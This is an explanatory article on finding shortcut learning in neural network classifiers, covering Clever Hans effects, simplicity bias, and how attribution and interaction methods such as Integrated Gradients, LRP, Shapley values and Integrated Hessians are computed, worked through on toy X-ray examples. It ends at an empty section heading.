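# Explanation-based debugging of neural networks: finding and fixing learned shortcuts

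## What a shortcut is and why test accuracy misses it

Explanation-based debugging finds and corrects faults in a neural network by examining what its predictions depend on. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Many networks are classifiers, which take an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and return one label from a fixed list. Developers collect examples with known labels. A training procedure then adjusts the weights in small steps to bring the network's answers closer to those labels, without anyone writing the rule that leads from input to label.

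Developers usually estimate how the classifier will do on new inputs with a held-out test. They split their data at random, train on one part and measure accuracy on the other. This detects when a network has only memorised its training examples, but not when it has learned a rule that depends on peculiarities in how the data was collected, because a random split leaves those peculiarities in both parts.

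*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with that arrangement but no better than chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, so it had learned location. At least three rules fit the original data (shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and testing on more data of the same kind can't show which one the network uses.

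### Spurious correlations, shortcuts and Clever Hans

A spurious correlation is a statistical link, in the available data, between the label and a cue that is irrelevant to the task. The cue becomes a shortcut only when a model relies on it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes the same distinction and traces spurious correlations to two sources. Some exist in the world. For example, waterbirds spend more time near water, so a watery background predicts the label "waterbird". Others come from how people gathered the data, as when every photograph of a waterbird has a photographer's signature and no photograph of a landbird does. Whether a cue is spurious depends on the task. If the task is to classify habitats, the water is the relevant feature.

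A model that gives right answers by using a shortcut is called a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse in Germany in the early 1900s that seemed to read, count and calculate, answering by tapping a foot. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst described the tests that explained the performance. When the questioner knew the number on a card, the horse tapped it correctly in 98% of 42 trials. When nobody present knew it, the horse was correct in 8% of 49 trials. Pfungst then fitted the horse with large blinders. It answered correctly in 89% of trials when it could see the questioner and in 6% when it could not. The questioner unintentionally jerked their head up slightly when the taps reached the right number, and the horse stopped. Asking more questions in the usual way would not have exposed this, because the horse would have kept answering correctly.

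### A 98% score from a model that reads only the marker

Suppose a test set has 500 images of dogs and 500 of cats, and a small printed marker appears on 98% of the dog images and 2% of the cat images. A network uses only the marker, answering "dog" when it is present and "cat" when it is absent. The images fall into four groups, one for each combination of label (dog or cat) and cue (marker present or absent).

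| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, marker | 490 | 490 | 100% |
| Dog, no marker | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Cat, marker | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Cat, no marker | 490 | 490 | 100% |

The network classifies 980 images correctly, so its accuracy is 98%. Its average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the four groups, is 50%, the same as random guessing. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where it does worst, is 0%.

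Real networks come close to this. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) built datasets with the same proportions and trained a standard image network, ResNet-18, on 800 images. They kept 200 for validation, which developers use to choose between versions of a model. In the simplest dataset, the network had to judge whether a small square was dark or bright, and the background's brightness matched the answer 98% of the time. Validation accuracy was 97.5%, but on the same 200 images average group accuracy was 49.7% and worst-group accuracy was 0%. The network misjudged all four images whose background didn't match the answer and only one of the other 196. On a balanced test set with 400 images in each group, it scored 51.1%.

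Group accuracies help only a developer who already knows the cue and can sort images by it. They are also unreliable when a group contains too few exceptions. Each small group in that validation set held two images, so one lucky answer would have raised its accuracy by 50 points. Group accuracies on the training data didn't reveal the shortcut either. The network scored 100% in every group there, since it could memorise the eight exceptions in each small group.

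Another remedy is to test on data from a different source. In *Model Science*, Biecek and Samek (2025) rank evaluations by how severely they test a model. They place the random split low, as a test on "optimistic" data. Tests on data from another period, region or device rank higher, and networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays have lost much of their accuracy on such data. A deliberate search for inputs that break the model ranks higher still. But data from another source may not exist before deployment, and data from a second hospital would not expose the shortcut if that hospital prints the same marker on its images. Explanations are appealing because they might reveal a model's reliance on a shortcut before anyone has data on which the shortcut fails.

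### Why networks take the simpler cue

When an image contains both a marker and an animal, a network could learn to use either, because the training images and labels don't specify how to solve the task. In practice, networks often use the simpler cue. Researchers call this simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to settle on simple rules even when more complex ones would work as well or better. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) illustrates it with the task of telling white swans from bears. A rule based on colour is simple and works except on polar bears, while a rule based on shape is almost always right but harder to express.

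Their main image experiment joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph. A zero always went with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to give the label. Performance fell to chance when they shuffled the digits among the test images, but did not change when they shuffled the photographs. In synthetic data, networks relied on the simplest cue even when every complex cue predicted the label better. Networks may not ignore the photograph entirely, however. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the digit-and-photograph task and finds that networks do generally attend to the photograph, if their top-ranked components are treated as their most important features.

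A cue can be "simple" in more than one sense. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it. In one experiment, a ResNet-18 classified images of a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label. When the circle was larger, the network relied on its colour more than an optimal classifier would, even though the square's colour was more predictive. Linear models showed almost none of this bias, and adding layers increased it. The bias may explain why networks often rely on the background, which fills so much of a photograph, rather than the object in front.

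LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that a two-layer network learns a shortcut first in a small case where the label depends on whether two binary inputs differ, and a third input agrees with the label in most examples. The network learns the third input exponentially fast, which holds back its learning of the real rule. As the number of inputs grows and exceptions become vanishingly rare, accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the third input agrees with the label and to 0% on the exceptions, even with enough data to learn the real rule if the third input were absent. When exceptions remain a constant share of the data, they have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the real rule too, but keeps the shortcut. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, also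 find that shortcut features keep a larger influence on the output after training has finished.

Whether more data would help depends on what the data contain. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model training as a search for the rule *p* with the lowest total cost

L(*p*) + N × D(*p*),

where L(*p*) is the number of bits it takes to describe the rule, N the number of training examples, and D(*p*) the average number of extra bits per label that the rule's errors cost. A complex real rule displaces a simple cue once N exceeds the difference in L divided by the difference in D. For the marker that agrees with the label 98% of the time, D comes to about 0.14 bits per image if the real rule makes no errors. Over 1,000 training images the real rule therefore pays for itself only if its description is at most some 141 bits longer, roughly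 the length of eighteen typed characters. With 100,000 images the allowance is a hundred times larger. If the marker agreed with the label every time, the difference in D would be zero and no quantity of data would bring about the switch. In experiments with coloured digits, trained networks moved from one cue to another in the order this account predicts. It also predicts a risk at the far end, where very large datasets make it worthwhile to learn complicated cues that hold only in the places the data came from.

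A strong correlation in the data does not establish that a network uses it. Delzer and Bender trained another ResNet-18 to recognise blond hair in photographs where the person's gender agreed with the label 98% of the time, the same strength as the background cue in the squares experiment. On test images, average group accuracy was 72.7% and worst-group accuracy was 38.2%. These figures are poor, but they are far from showing total reliance on gender. Delzer and Bender attribute the difference between the two experiments to the cue, because recognising gender takes many facial features. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of text classifiers, therefore first lists the attributes that shift the probability of a label in the data, then tests causally which of them the classifier exploits. Mild cases may even be benign. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational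 Associations* (2024) reports that relatively small amounts of bias in the training data improved accuracy on a fair test set. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) uses the word "harmful" only for a cue that can trigger the label when the object is absent.

### The debugging cycle

Another of Delzer and Bender's datasets shows how developers go from suspecting a shortcut to fixing it. They added a watermark to photographs of faces, bold on most smiling faces and faint on most of the others, then trained a network to recognise the smiling ones.

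The work begins with explanations called attributions, which score each input feature's contribution to one prediction. Drawn over the image, these scores form a heatmap. Here the heatmaps highlighted the watermark, which suggested that the network treats a bold watermark as a sign of smiling. This hypothesis needs a test because the method that produces the heatmaps can be wrong. The direct test is to change the suspected cue, leave everything else alone and see whether the answer changes. Pfungst did this with the horse by using blinders. Delzer and Bender used a counterfactual, a minimally altered input that changes the prediction. On one unsmiling face, the alteration made the watermark bolder and left the mouth as it was, and the prediction switched to "smiling".

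The developer then repairs the network by changing the data, the training objective or the model, and tests it again on data where the cue no longer predicts the label. On 19,400 faces divided equally among the four groups, the original network scored 51.3%. The best of five repairs raised this to 79.6%, but accuracy in the worst group was still only 51.2%, so a developer with that result would repeat the process.

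### Faithfulness and plausibility

The cycle depends on distinguishing an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility. Faithfulness is how well the explanation reflects what the model uses, and plausibility is how well it matches what a person thinks the model should use. Suppose a network classifies a picture of a smiling face by its watermark. A heatmap centred on the watermark is faithful but implausible. If another method highlighted the mouth instead, most viewers would find that heatmap more convincing, but it would hide the fault.

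A viewer can judge a heatmap's plausibility by looking at it, but checking its faithfulness requires intervening on the input or the model. An odd-looking heatmap may therefore point to a fault in the network or in the method that drew it. A sensible-looking heatmap, even a faithful one, is weak evidence that the network has no shortcut because, as Delzer and Bender note, not every input contains the cue, and a network with a shortcut can use valid features on the inputs that lack it.

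### The dispute over unsuspected shortcuts

Some researchers say explanation checks should be required before deployment, because a good test score cannot rule out a shortcut. Biecek and Samek argue more broadly for rigorous verification before models enter fields such as medicine and law, and they list explanation and verification among the four pillars of the work. Others doubt that explanations reveal shortcuts nobody suspected. In the watermark case, the people reading the heatmaps already knew about the watermark because they had put it there.

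Delzer and Bender's attempt to find shortcuts without already knowing the cue gives some support to this doubt. They used a method that clusters the heatmaps of a whole dataset, so that a person can review a few strategies instead of hundreds of pictures. The method produced no usable clusters for four of their nine dataset versions. For some of the others it worked only after extensive tuning, and they question whether someone who did not already know the cue could have repeated the result. Some experiments with planted shortcuts, cues that experimenters add so that they know what a model has learned to rely on, also support the doubt. Reports of shortcuts found in real models cannot settle the question alone, because nobody reports a shortcut that everyone missed. Settling it also requires experiments in which someone knows the cue but the person reading the explanations does not.

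## How attribution explanations are computed

An attribution method takes a trained model, one input and one number from the model's output, usually the score for a class, and divides that number among the input's features. In an image the features are pixels or patches, and in a sentence they are words. Methods differ over what a feature's share should be, which is easiest to see on a model small enough to work out by hand. Suppose a network scores chest X-rays for a disease by the rule

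f(m, o) = min(1, m + o),

where m is the strength of a marker printed on the image and o the strength of a real sign of the disease, such as an opacity in the lung. The score rises with either cue and stops at 1. On a sick patient's X-ray that has both, m = o = 1 and the score is 1. The diagnosis is right, but the marker is a shortcut, because a healthy patient's X-ray with the marker (m = 1, o = 0) would also score 1. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used a network of this form to show that several common methods give neither input any credit.

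### Input gradients

The gradient for a feature is the rate at which the score changes when the feature changes slightly. Training already uses a backward pass through the network to compute how each weight affects the error, and extending that pass to the input gives the gradient for every pixel at once. Developers draw these gradients as a heatmap, sometimes after multiplying each one by its pixel's value. This product, called gradient × input, is analogous to a feature's contribution in a linear model, which is its coefficient times its value.

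On the sick patient's X-ray, m + o = 2, well above the ceiling. Slightly changing the marker or the opacity leaves the score at 1, which researchers call saturation, so both gradients and both products are 0.

Gradients of deep networks are also noisy. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, fed an image network successive frames from a video of an athlete lifting a barbell, and the gradient for "barbell" changed much faster than the score did. A variant called SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many copies of the input with random noise added. This steadies the heatmap, but it helps with saturation only if the noise is large enough to reach inputs where the score still changes. Another variant, Grad-CAM, applies to convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. It weights the response map of each filter in the last convolutional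 layer by that map's average gradient, adds the weighted maps and keeps the positive part, which gives a coarse heatmap of image regions.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with saturation by following the gradient along a route instead of reading it at one point. The route starts at a baseline input x′, which represents the absence of evidence (a black image, in their work on photographs), and runs in a straight line to the actual input x. The attribution of feature i is

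IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the feature's average gradient along the route. Multiplying it by the distance the feature has moved turns it into an amount of score.

For the X-ray, let the baseline be m = o = 0. The route passes through the points (α, α), where the score is min(1, 2α). Each feature's gradient is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so its average is 0.5. The marker and the opacity each get an attribution of 0.5.

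The attributions add up to 1, the difference between the score at the input and at the baseline. This property is called completeness. Each small step along the route changes the score by the sum, over all features, of the feature's gradient times the distance it moves. Adding up these terms for one feature over all the steps gives its attribution, so adding up all the attributions gives the total change in score.

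Software approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of points. With five points (α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1), each feature in the example would get only 0.4, and the total of 0.8 would show that the approximation was too coarse. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend this check, and found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. With a single point, at the input itself, the method becomes gradient × input and gives 0 again.

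The researchers also used attributions to find faults in networks. A network that classified questions by the type of answer expected had learned to treat the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. In a network that predicted the activity of molecules, atoms with different neighbours got identical attributions, which led the researchers to a flaw in the architecture.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

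Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, starts with the score at the output and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron k divides its amount, the relevance Rₖ, among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed. A neuron j in the layer below collects

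Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ) × Rₖ,

where aⱼ is its activation, wⱼₖ is the weight of its connection to k, and zₖ is the sum of everything that k receives. The process ends at the pixels. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), which applied explanation methods to shortcuts, compares the rule to Kirchhoff's laws for electric circuits, since all the relevance that enters a neuron flows on to the layer below. There is one leak. Neurons usually add a constant, the bias, to their weighted sum, and relevance assigned to a bias stays there because nothing feeds it, as *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) points out.

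In the X-ray example, a network can compute f as 1 − h, with one hidden neuron h = max(0, 1 − m − o). When both cues are present, h is 0 and contributes nothing, so all the relevance leaks to the constant 1, and the marker and opacity get 0. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) gives the general reason, which is that in networks built from piecewise linear functions like this one, the basic rule gives the same result as gradient × input.

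Practitioners therefore often use modified rules. The γ rule replaces each weight w with w + γw⁺, where w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and the user chooses γ. This makes positive contributions count for more. It doesn't change the attributions in the network just described. But another network could compute the same scores using the formula max(0, m + o) − max(0, m + o − 1). For that network, the rule with γ = 1 assigns 0.44 each to the marker and the opacity, and 0.11 to a bias.

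LRP can give different explanations for two networks that give the same score to every X-ray. Sundararajan and colleagues showed this with another pair of networks and consider it a defect, because details that never affect the output should not affect its explanation. The case for LRP is mostly practical. Samek and colleagues used a heatmap's compressed file size as a rough measure of how hard it is to read. For one network, LRP's heatmaps averaged 1.8 kilobytes and those of Integrated Gradients averaged 5.8.

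### Occlusion and LIME

Occlusion needs no gradients. The developer covers one patch of the image, runs the model again and records how far the score drops. Covering the marker on the sick patient's X-ray gives f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = 1 − 1 = 0, and covering the opacity also gives 0, because either cue alone is enough for a score of 1. Covering both with a larger patch would lower the score by 1 but would not show which one mattered.

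A shortcut can therefore be missing from both gradient and occlusion heatmaps when the image also contains a real sign of the disease. A developer relying on these heatmaps might approve a network that diagnoses the disease in any healthy patient whose X-ray has the marker. Occlusion would reveal this fault on such a patient's X-ray, where f(1, 0) − f(0, 0) = 1, but the data contain few of these X-rays when the marker nearly always accompanies the disease.

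LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) removes features in combinations. It divides the image into segments, blanks out random selections of them to make many variants, and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear model that predicts the score from which segments are present, giving more weight to variants that resemble the original, and uses each segment's coefficient as its attribution.

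The X-ray has four variants. Three (both cues, marker only, opacity only) score 1, and the one with neither cue scores 0. With equal weights, the fit gives each cue a coefficient of 0.5. A different weighting could give the intact image weight 1, each variant missing one cue 0.1, and the variant missing both 0.01. Each coefficient then falls to 0.09, because the only variant with a different score has little effect on the fit. Sundararajan and colleagues object more generally that the variants LIME samples are not guaranteed to extend beyond the region where the score is flat.

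### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the features are the players. Starting from the baseline, add the features one at a time and credit each with the change in score when it arrives, then average over every possible order. If the marker comes first, it gets 1 and the opacity adds nothing. If the opacity comes first, the credit is reversed. The average is 0.5 each. In general, feature i gets

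φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where d is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that excludes i, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. As Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, this is the only division that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total, interchangeable features get equal shares, a feature that never changes the score gets nothing, and the shares for a weighted sum of two games are the weighted sums of the shares in each.

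Shapley values and Integrated Gradients give the same result for this X-ray, but they can differ. If the marker were three times as strong (m = 3, o = 1), the Shapley values would still be 0.5 each, since either cue alone is enough to reach the ceiling. Integrated Gradients would give the marker 0.75 and the opacity 0.25, since the marker accounts for three quarters of the rise. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar case and say that preferring one answer to the other is "somewhat subjective".

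Computing attributions also requires a definition of an absent feature. The interventional version replaces absent features with reference values, regardless of the other features. The conditional version averages the model's score over cases in the data that share the features still present. Suppose a network ignores the marker (f = o), and half of the X-rays in the data have both cues while the other half have neither. The interventional version gives the marker 0. In the conditional version, the presence of either cue implies the other, so whichever is added first raises the expected score from 0.5 to 1, and averaging over both orders gives each cue 0.25. A developer looking for shortcuts would then mistake a spurious correlation in the data for one that the network uses. Sarpong and Commey regard the interventional version as the natural one for debugging. However, it runs the model on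 combinations that the data never contain, such as a marker without an opacity, where the model's behaviour may be arbitrary.

### Access and running time

| Method | What it measures | What it needs | Cost of one explanation | Marker's score in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Effect of a slight change | Gradients | One forward and one backward pass | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | Change in score built up from the baseline | Gradients and a baseline | Usually 20 to 300 gradient computations | 0.5 |
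| LRP | Share of the score passed back through the layers | Access to every layer, and a rule for each type | About three forward passes | 0 or 0.44 |
| Occlusion | Drop in score when one patch is covered | Outputs only | One run per patch | 0 |
| LIME | Slope of a linear fit to nearby variants | Outputs only | One run per variant | 0.09 or 0.5 |
| Shapley values | Average change over all orders | Outputs only | 2ᵈ runs if exact | 0.5 |

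Methods that need only outputs work on any model, including one that developers can reach only through an online service, but they take longer to run. Samek and colleagues timed three methods on a graphics processor, using the image network VGG-16. Occlusion produced 2.4 explanations per second, Integrated Gradients 5.8 and LRP 204. The difference matters to a developer who wants a heatmap for every image in a large dataset.

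LRP has had a different drawback, the work of writing rules for each new architecture. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) reduces this work by running LRP on the graph of operations that software such as PyTorch already records to compute gradients.

Computing exact Shapley values for images takes too many model runs to be practical. Twenty features already require over a million runs, and a 100 × 100 image has 10,000 pixels. Adding those pixels one at a time in a single order would alone take 10,000 runs. Developers therefore group pixels into segments and test only a sample of the possible combinations. KernelSHAP, a widely used method, fits a linear model to masked variants of the input, as LIME does, but weights them so that fitting every possible variant would give the exact Shapley values.

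### How the baseline changes the scores

Suppose a network detects black ink at a single pixel, whose value p ranges from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and outputs the score 1 − p. An image with ink at that pixel has p = 0 and a score of 1. With a white baseline, Integrated Gradients changes p from 1 to 0. The gradient is −1 throughout, so the pixel's attribution is (0 − 1) × (−1) = 1. With a black baseline, p does not change, so the pixel's attribution is 0, even though the score depends only on that pixel.

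Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the baseline scores close to zero, which would catch this error because the black baseline scores 1. But a low score isn't enough, because a photograph of a microscope with a few carefully altered pixels may also score zero for "elephant", and the attributions would then partly describe the microscope. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the black image for photographs and, for text, a vector of zeros in place of each word. Sarpong and Commey disagree about photographs. They consider a baseline of zeros almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average image.

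Another option is to average the attributions over several baselines drawn from the training data, as Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) do in *Explaining Explanations*. This avoids depending on one arbitrary image, but it can hide a shortcut because some of those images contain it. If half of the baselines in the X-ray example had both cues, the marker's score would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. A baseline used to test a particular cue should therefore lack that cue.

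### Concepts and training examples

A heatmap shows where the important pixels are, but not which property of them matters. A bright patch over a marker could reflect the marker's shape, brightness or position. Concept activation vectors test for a specific concept using the network's internal activations. The developer collects images that have the concept, such as a printed marker, and images that lack it, and records their activations at one layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations, and the direction that separates them is the concept activation vector. The gradient of the class score along this direction measures whether strengthening the concept would raise the score. This measure is still a gradient, so saturation can bring it to zero.

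The developer must suspect a concept before collecting examples of it. Some later methods find concepts without labelled examples, for instance by clustering activations. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026) review these methods in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* and object that directions inside one network aren't generally comparable with those inside another. Their own method describes the input as a combination of elements from a fixed dictionary, such as edges at various angles, and attributes the prediction to those elements.

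Other explanations point to the training data. Influence functions estimate how much the error on one test image would rise if a given training image had been left out, without retraining the network. The estimate is

(1/n) × ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(train),

where n is the number of training images, ∇L is the gradient of an image's error with respect to the network's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training error. Inverting H is the expensive part, so software approximates it for large networks. The developer ranks the training images by this number and looks at those at the top. If the images that most support a diagnosis share a marker but show different signs of disease, the marker becomes a suspect.

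### What a high score allows a developer to conclude

Integrated Gradients and interventional Shapley values both give a score of exactly 0 to any feature the model doesn't depend on. So, apart from approximation errors, a clearly nonzero score means that the output depends on the feature somewhere among the inputs the method tried. According to Sarpong and Commey, some LRP rules can give relevance even to a feature that the model ignores.

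The score does not establish what would happen if the feature were removed or added. Three different models all score 1 on the sick patient's X-ray, and both Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give the marker 0.5 in each:

| Model | Marker's attribution | Sick patient's score without the marker | Healthy patient's score with the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, m + o) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| (m + o) / 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
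| m × o | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

A network that computes the product misses the disease when the marker is absent, while one that computes the capped sum finds disease in healthy patients when the marker is present. The attribution is 0.5 in both cases, even though the errors harm different patients. Pairwise scores, such as those of Janizek and colleagues, can distinguish some of these cases, as can running the model on edited X-rays.

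An attribution also gives no information about the disease itself. Sarpong and Commey found published papers that treat a high score as evidence that a feature matters to the underlying phenomenon. If the opacity had scored 0.9, that would show only how this network responds to this X-ray relative to the chosen baseline. Determining whether opacities indicate the disease requires evidence from patients.

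## How interaction explanations are computed, and what they add

An attribution of 0.5 does not tell a developer whether a network needs the marker, can do without it, or simply adds it to the other evidence. Interaction explanations separate these cases by scoring features together. For two features, the basic quantity is the pair effect,

Δ = f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither).

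On an X-ray without an opacity, adding the marker changes the score by f(marker only) − f(neither). On an X-ray with an opacity, it changes the score by f(both) − f(opacity only). The pair effect is the second change minus the first, which is how much the opacity raises or lowers the marker's effect. It is also how much the marker raises or lowers the opacity's effect.

| Model | Neither | Marker only | Opacity only | Both | Pair effect | Shapley value of each cue when both are present |
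|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m × o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0.5 |
| (m + o) / 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| min(1, m + o) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

The pair effect is positive when the cues have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, as in the product, where neither cue has any effect alone. It is negative when their joint effect is smaller than that sum, as in the capped sum, where either cue can replace the other. The exclusive-or network reports disease when exactly one cue is present, so each cue cancels the other.

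With two features, a feature's Shapley value equals its effect alone plus half the pair effect. This gives 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 for the product, 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the capped sum and 1 − 1 = 0 for the exclusive-or. *InstaSHAP* (2025) gives the general rule that Shapley values divide each interaction's value evenly among its features.

This division can hide a serious fault. Suppose the exclusive-or network misses a sick patient whose X-ray has both the opacity and the marker. Both Shapley values are 0, the same as for a healthy patient with neither cue, although removing the marker would restore the diagnosis. Occlusion would reveal this fault, because covering either cue raises the score from 0 to 1. But in the capped sum, occlusion gives 0 for both cues, while their Shapley values are 0.5 each.

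A developer who already suspects two particular features can measure the pair effect and both separate effects without a special method, by running the model four times on edited X-rays. This is harder when nobody knows which features to edit, because a text of 1,000 words contains 499,500 pairs of words.

### Integrated Hessians

Janizek and colleagues score all the pairs at once by applying Integrated Gradients to itself. The attribution φᵢ of feature i depends on the whole input, so it is a function like any other, and Integrated Gradients can divide it among the features. The share that goes to feature j is

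Γᵢⱼ(x) = φⱼ(φᵢ)(x).

The product m × o, with a baseline of m = o = 0, shows how this works. The gradient of the score with respect to m is o, which grows from 0 to its final value along the route and so averages o/2. Multiplying by m gives the marker's attribution, φₘ = mo/2. The second application treats mo/2 as the score. Its gradients with respect to m and o are o/2 and m/2, which both average 0.25 along the route to m = o = 1. The marker's attribution of 0.5 therefore consists of 0.25 for the marker itself and 0.25 for its interaction with the opacity. The opacity's attribution divides in the same way.

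For two different features, the general formula is

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ × ∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ.

The second derivative measures how quickly the gradient for one feature changes as the other feature changes. The table of all these derivatives is called the Hessian matrix, which gives Integrated Hessians its name. Each application of Integrated Gradients adds one integral.

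The interaction values also satisfy completeness, since the entries Γᵢⱼ for each feature i sum to its attribution φᵢ, and the entries for all the features sum to f(x) − f(x′). The entry Γᵢᵢ is the feature's main effect, which equals its attribution minus its interactions with the other features.

| Model | Pair effect | Main effect of each cue | Interaction entry (counted twice) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
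| m × o | +1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| min(1, m + o) | −1 | 0.67 | −0.17 | 1 |
| m + o − 2mo (exclusive-or) | −2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The interaction entries have the same signs as the pair effects but different sizes. In the product, the pair effect is the entire score, while Integrated Hessians gives half of the score to the main effects. This happens because strengthening the marker raises the marker's own attribution once some opacity is present. A marker on its own scores 0, so a developer would be wrong to read the main effect of 0.25 as that score.

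### Smoothing the network first

Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z. Their scores are piecewise linear, so the second derivatives are 0 everywhere except at the kinks, where they don't exist. The capped sum is such a network, and its interaction comes entirely from the kink where the score reaches the ceiling. Software that samples points along the route misses the kink and returns an interaction of 0. The main effects are then 0.85 each and total 1.69 instead of 1, so checking completeness would reveal the error.

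Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU in the trained network with a smooth curve,

SoftPlus(z) = (1/k) × log(1 + e^(kz)),

which approaches the ReLU as k increases. No retraining is necessary. The values for the capped sum in the table are the limits for very large k. A smaller k makes the integral easier to approximate, but the smoothed network differs more from the one that the developer wants to explain.

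### Why one model misread "not bad"

Janizek and colleagues compared DistilBERT, a language network pretrained on a large body of text, with a small convolutional network trained from scratch. Both classified film reviews as positive or negative, with validation accuracies of 91% and 82%, respectively. DistilBERT classified the sentence "this movie was not bad" as positive with 98.2% confidence, while the convolutional network classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence.

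In DistilBERT, "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction, although "bad" is a negative word. In the smaller convolutional network, most interactions were negative, including those of "movie" with "not" and with "bad". This suggests that the smaller network had not learned how negation reverses an adjective. Testing both networks on a set of reviews with negated adjectives would show how much of the nine-point gap in accuracy this fault explains, which a single sentence can't show.

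The sign of an interaction is easy to misread in a sentence with several negative words. DistilBERT was 99.81% confident that "a bad movie" is negative and 99.84% confident about a version with three more insults. The score was already near its limit, so each added adjective changed it less, and the adjectives interacted positively with one another. This positive sign reflects redundancy, as the negative sign does in the capped sum. The signs differ because these words push the score down.

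In experiments where the true interactions were known, the method's accuracy varied with the function being learned. Janizek and colleagues trained networks on synthetic data with five features and compared the computed interactions with the true ones. The rank correlation on individual examples was 0.99 when the label was a sum of products, but only 0.31 when it was a sum of minimums and maximums. In the second case, the ranking was still perfect after averaging over the dataset. The ranking for a single input is therefore least reliable for functions with a kink like the one in the capped sum.

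Integrated Hessians only measures interactions between pairs of features. Other pairwise methods suit particular kinds of network. For example, BiLRP extends LRP to networks that compare two inputs. A developer who knows which interaction is unwanted can also penalise it during training.

### Shapley interaction indices

With more than two features, the pair effect depends on which other features are present. Suppose a network computes m × o × s, where s indicates a certain type of scanner. The pair effect of the marker and the opacity is 0 without the scanner and 1 with it. The Shapley interaction index averages over these situations:

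φᵢⱼ = Σ_T [ |T|! (d − |T| − 2)! / (d − 1)! ] × [ v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T) ],

where T runs over every set of the other features. In the scanner example, both situations have weight 1/2, so the index is 0.5. With only two features, it equals the pair effect.

The same idea extends to larger sets of features. For three features, the bracket becomes the pair effect with the third feature present minus the pair effect without it. A fourth-order interaction compares the 16 ways of keeping or removing four features and measures the part of their joint effect that single, pairwise and three-way effects don't explain.

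These scores don't add up to the prediction. For the product, the index gives 1 to the pair, and the Shapley values give another 0.5 to each cue. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) lists later versions, including the Shapley–Taylor index and Faith-Shap, that divide the prediction among all sets up to a chosen size. Both give the product's entire score to the pair and nothing to either cue alone.

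Computing interactions exactly takes 2ᵈ model runs for d features, as it does for Shapley values, and estimating them by sampling is still slow. Janizek and colleagues calculated that scoring all pairs of 500 features for 1,000 inputs would take about 1,000 hours, even with only 200 random samples in the estimate. Scoring larger sets takes even longer, because there are so many of them. A 1,000-word text has about 41 billion possible sets of four words.

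### How SPEX avoids testing every combination

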